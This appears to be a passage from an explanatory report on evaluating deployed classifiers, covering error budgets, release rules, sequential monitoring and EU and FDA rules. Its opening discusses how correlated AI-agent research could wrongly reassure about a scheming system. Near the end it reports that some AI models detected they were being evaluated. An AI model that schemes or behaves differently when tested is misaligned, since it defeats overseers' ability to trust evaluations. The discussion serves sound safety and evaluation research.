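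They imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but share an assumption, such as one theory of how language models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and an honest system is twice as likely as a scheming one to produce each paper's reassuring result. Ten independent results would reduce the chance of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming system would produce the reassuring results as often as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and more papers with the same assumption would hardly change it.

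Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to be more correlated than human research, because the agents may share weights, training data and the biases of the same reward signal. They argue for this but do not measure the correlation. Results from the judge panels suggest that correlation between language models can be substantial, although grading answers is a much narrower task than research.

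One reply is that human researchers also share assumptions, and later experiments have usually corrected the resulting errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for many fields but argue that alignment research may not get the same opportunity, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

One could also rely on a few decisive papers, whose shared assumptions are easier to trace. Bowkis and colleagues object that if an agent selects those papers, people must trust its judgement about which ones matter. They suggest that Bayesian belief networks may help, because they represent how the uncertainties in a safety argument depend on one another. But a network can include only the dependencies that someone has identified, so it may miss some, just as a list of nuisance parameters may be incomplete.

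## Reporting the result and deciding on release

No list of conditions is certain to be complete, so the evaluator should tell readers which conditions the interval allows for and which it leaves out. A report on the health authority's screening study could contain the following.

| Item | Screening study |
|---|---|
| Parameter of interest | Share of people with the disease among those who come for screening |
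| Conditions and ranges | False positive rate 5.0% ± 0.5 points, from earlier studies; true positive rate 0.90 ± 0.05, from 40 confirmed patients |
| Result under each condition | 1.6% or 0.4% if the false positive rate is 4.5% or 5.5%; 1.1% or 0.9% if the true positive rate is 0.85 or 0.95 |
| Interval (one standard error) | 1.0% ± 0.28 points (statistical) ± 0.59 points (systematic) |
| Coverage test | 68% when the pseudo-experiments simulate the earlier studies afresh; 4% if the true false positive rate is 6% and the earlier estimate stays at 5% |
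| Conditions left out | Infections that resemble the disease; reagents that the earlier studies did not use |

To separate the statistical and systematic parts of the interval, the evaluator repeats the fit with every nuisance parameter fixed at its best-fit value. The remaining error, 0.28 points, is the statistical part. The total error is 0.65 points, so the systematic part is √(0.65² − 0.28²) = 0.59 points.

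### The error budget

An error budget divides the total error among its causes.

| Source | Error in the share of sick people, in points | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 10,000 people | 0.28 | 19% |
| False positive rate, 0.05 ± 0.005 | 0.58 | 80% |
| True positive rate, 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.06 | 1% |
| Total | 0.65 | 100% |

The first two entries come from the likelihood for the screening result. For the third, a change of 0.05 in the true positive rate changes the estimated share by about 1% × 0.05/0.85, or 0.06 percentage points. As before, the squares of the errors add.

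Knowing the true positive rate exactly would reduce the total only to 0.64, so the next labels should provide information about false positives. The 2,000 healthy people in the earlier examples provide this, but examining flagged people is much more efficient.

| Next step | People examined | Error in the share of sick people, in points | Error in precision, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.65 | 10 |
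| Screen another 10,000 people | 0 | 0.62 | 9 |
| Confirm that 2,000 people are healthy | 2,000 | 0.49 | 7 |
| Examine 200 random flagged people | 200 | 0.18 | 3 |

Multiplying the flagged share by the precision gives the share of people who are both flagged and sick, 5.85% × 15.4% = 0.9%. Dividing this by the true positive rate gives the share who are sick, 1.0%, without using the false positive rate.

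The budget then has to be recalculated. The new total is 0.18 points, with contributions of 0.17 from the precision and 0.06 from the true positive rate, which is now the second-largest source of error. The 200 examinations covered only flagged people, so they provide no information about missed cases. If the classifier really found only 60% of sick people, the true share would be 1.5%.

### A release rule

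The authority should decide what it will tolerate before it sees the result. Here, the scans are worthwhile only if precision is at least 10%, which means at most nine false alarms in every ten flags. It should compare this minimum with the unfavourable end of the interval, which for precision is the lower end. A one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate.

The estimated precision is 15% in every row of the table, but the lower end is 0% with no further data, about 3% with the 2,000 healthy people and 11% with the 200 flagged people. Only the last result would justify starting the programme.

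The authority can also write the rule as a count and start the programme if at least 28 of the 200 flagged people are sick. If the true precision were 10%, at least 28 would be sick less than 5% of the time. If the precision is 15.4%, the programme has about a 74% chance of passing. Examining 300 flagged people and requiring at least 40 to be sick would raise that chance to about 86%.

The same rule can reject the classifier with the better test accuracy. In this invented example, a hospital is choosing between two tumour classifiers and accepts an error rate of up to 8%. The newer classifier is more sensitive to differences between scanners.

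| | Older classifier | Newer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal accuracy | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| Expected error rate in deployment | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Statistical uncertainty, in points | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Systematic uncertainty, in points | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Upper end of the interval | 7.3% | 8.4% |

The newer classifier has the higher nominal accuracy, but only the older one passes. A larger test of the old kind would not help the newer one much, because even without statistical uncertainty the upper end of its interval would be 8.3%. Labels from the hospital's own scanners would help. With 1,000 of them, the hospital could measure an error rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 points and lower the upper end to 6.1%. The hospital should therefore treat a failure of this kind as a reason to collect more labels, and reject a classifier outright only if the whole interval is above the limit.

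A reasonable objection to this rule is that the newer classifier is expected to make 1,000 fewer mistakes per 100,000 patients. If harm is proportional to the number of mistakes and the hospital must choose today, it should choose the newer one. The interval rule makes more sense when an error rate above the limit would be much worse than one below it. If the uncertainties follow bell curves, the newer classifier has about a 7% chance of exceeding 8%, compared with 0.5% for the older one.

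Testing many candidates weakens the rule. If ten classifiers all have error rates exactly at the limit and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that manufacturers set success criteria in advance, plan for multiple comparisons and hide the test data from developers.

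### Sequential tests after release

A test that is valid when run once becomes unreliable if the hospital repeats it every week and stops at the first alarm. A sequential test accounts for the repetition. The hospital could use one to check, for example, whether the error rate has risen from 6% to 12%.

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each labelled case, multiply the score by 0.12/0.06 = 2 if the classifier was wrong, or by 0.88/0.94 = 0.936 if it was right.
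3. Raise an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the error rate is still 6%, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 = 1. A theorem by Jean Ville then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%, however often the hospital checks it. If the error rate is 12%, the alarm takes about 120 labelled cases on average. The test is poor at detecting smaller increases because the score tends to shrink whenever the error rate is below about 8.7%.

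Podkopaev and Ramdas developed the labelled monitor described earlier, and Schirmer and colleagues extend it. It tracks the average error since release and does not require the hospital to choose an alternative such as 12%. Its guarantee on false alarms requires only that the cases are independent and the loss has known limits. Schirmer and colleagues' experiments used a tolerance of 5 points and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, which a hospital might find too high.

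An error rate averaged over all cases since release can be slow to show a change. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% on its first 1,000 cases and 20% afterwards, the average takes another 500 cases to reach 10%. The hospital could start a new monitor every quarter, giving each a quarter of the year's permitted false-alarm rate.

### Classifiers that adapt to their inputs

Some classifiers keep changing after release. In test-time adaptation, the software adjusts the network on each batch of unlabelled inputs, for example by making its predictions more confident. This can help with noisy images, but the classifier in use is no longer the one the evaluator tested. In the worst case, the adapted classifier assigns every input to the same class.

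The monitor from Schirmer and colleagues averages the error over successive versions of the network. When labels are unavailable, it uses low confidence as a sign of error, but adaptation can raise confidence without improving accuracy. They therefore run each new version on the same 1,000 labelled cases from the original setting and choose a new confidence threshold for it.

With the strongest noise added to ImageNet photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches for all four adaptation methods the researchers tested. On satellite images from later years, the error rose but stayed within the tolerance, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm. The researchers also deliberately caused a collapse by making the network adapt too fast, and the monitor detected it soon after the error exceeded the tolerance.

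The label-free version's main assumption failed throughout the strongest-noise test for a network that did not adapt, because the network's threshold stayed fixed. For methods that adapt only the last layer, confidence was too poor a signal, and the researchers had to use each input's distance to the nearest class centre instead. Checking the assumption in deployment requires labels, so a hospital should still have doctors label a small random sample.

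### When to evaluate again

The hospital should decide in advance what will trigger a new evaluation. Reasonable triggers include the following.

- The sequential test raises an alarm.
- A listed condition leaves its range, for example if more than 30% of healthy people have another chronic illness.
- Someone changes the reagent, the threshold, the data-processing software or the classifier.
- The classifier moves to a new hospital or a new group of patients.

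If the disease has only become rarer, the authority can recalculate precision from the existing error rates, but a new reagent requires new measurements. The FDA's draft also suggests watching for missing values, duplicate records and changes in how people use the device, all of which could lower performance even if the patients haven't changed.

How often to check is still an open question. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for their NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They conclude that validated methods and best practices are still at an early stage. They also cite cases in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated, so the test itself can create a deployment shift.

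### The EU AI Act

The main European rule is in the AI Act and applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15*, the Act's text on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of all three and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the systems' accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

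Article 15 sets no numerical limit and does not require a confidence interval, so a provider could declare "94.5% accuracy" without saying how uncertain that figure is in deployment. The article leaves measurement methods to later work that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

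The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and credit assessment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. If a provider has put a system on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to the system's design. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

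Technical standards are also unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft on accuracy and robustness as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* and says work on a separate part about accuracy began only on 4 August 2026.

### Medical-device guidance

The FDA's draft is closer to the report described here. It recommends that manufacturers give confidence intervals for all performance estimates, report results by patient group, site and equipment, and describe known limitations. It also recommends testing performance under reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, where the risk justifies it. The recommendations are nonbinding, and the final version was still only on the FDA's list of planned guidance.

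The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Three sites could reveal an obvious failure, but they give a poor estimate of how much performance varies between sites. With three values, the interval based on the heavier-tailed distribution from the earlier section extends 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

The FDA finished its guidance on planned updates in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the performance they must achieve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then change an approved device as the plan describes without a supplementary application, if the device remains safe and effective. The plan could require each update to pass an interval rule like the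 one above before release.

The FDA asks in an August 2026 discussion paper whether to accept more uncertainty about medical devices that use generative AI before they are released, in return for more monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). Comments are due by 19 October 2026.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how quickly labels arrive. The sequential test above needed about 120 labelled cases to detect a rise in error from 6% to 12%. If doctors label every case, the classifier makes about 7 extra errors before the alarm. If they label one case in twenty, it makes about 144 before the alarm, which comes after about 2,400 patients.
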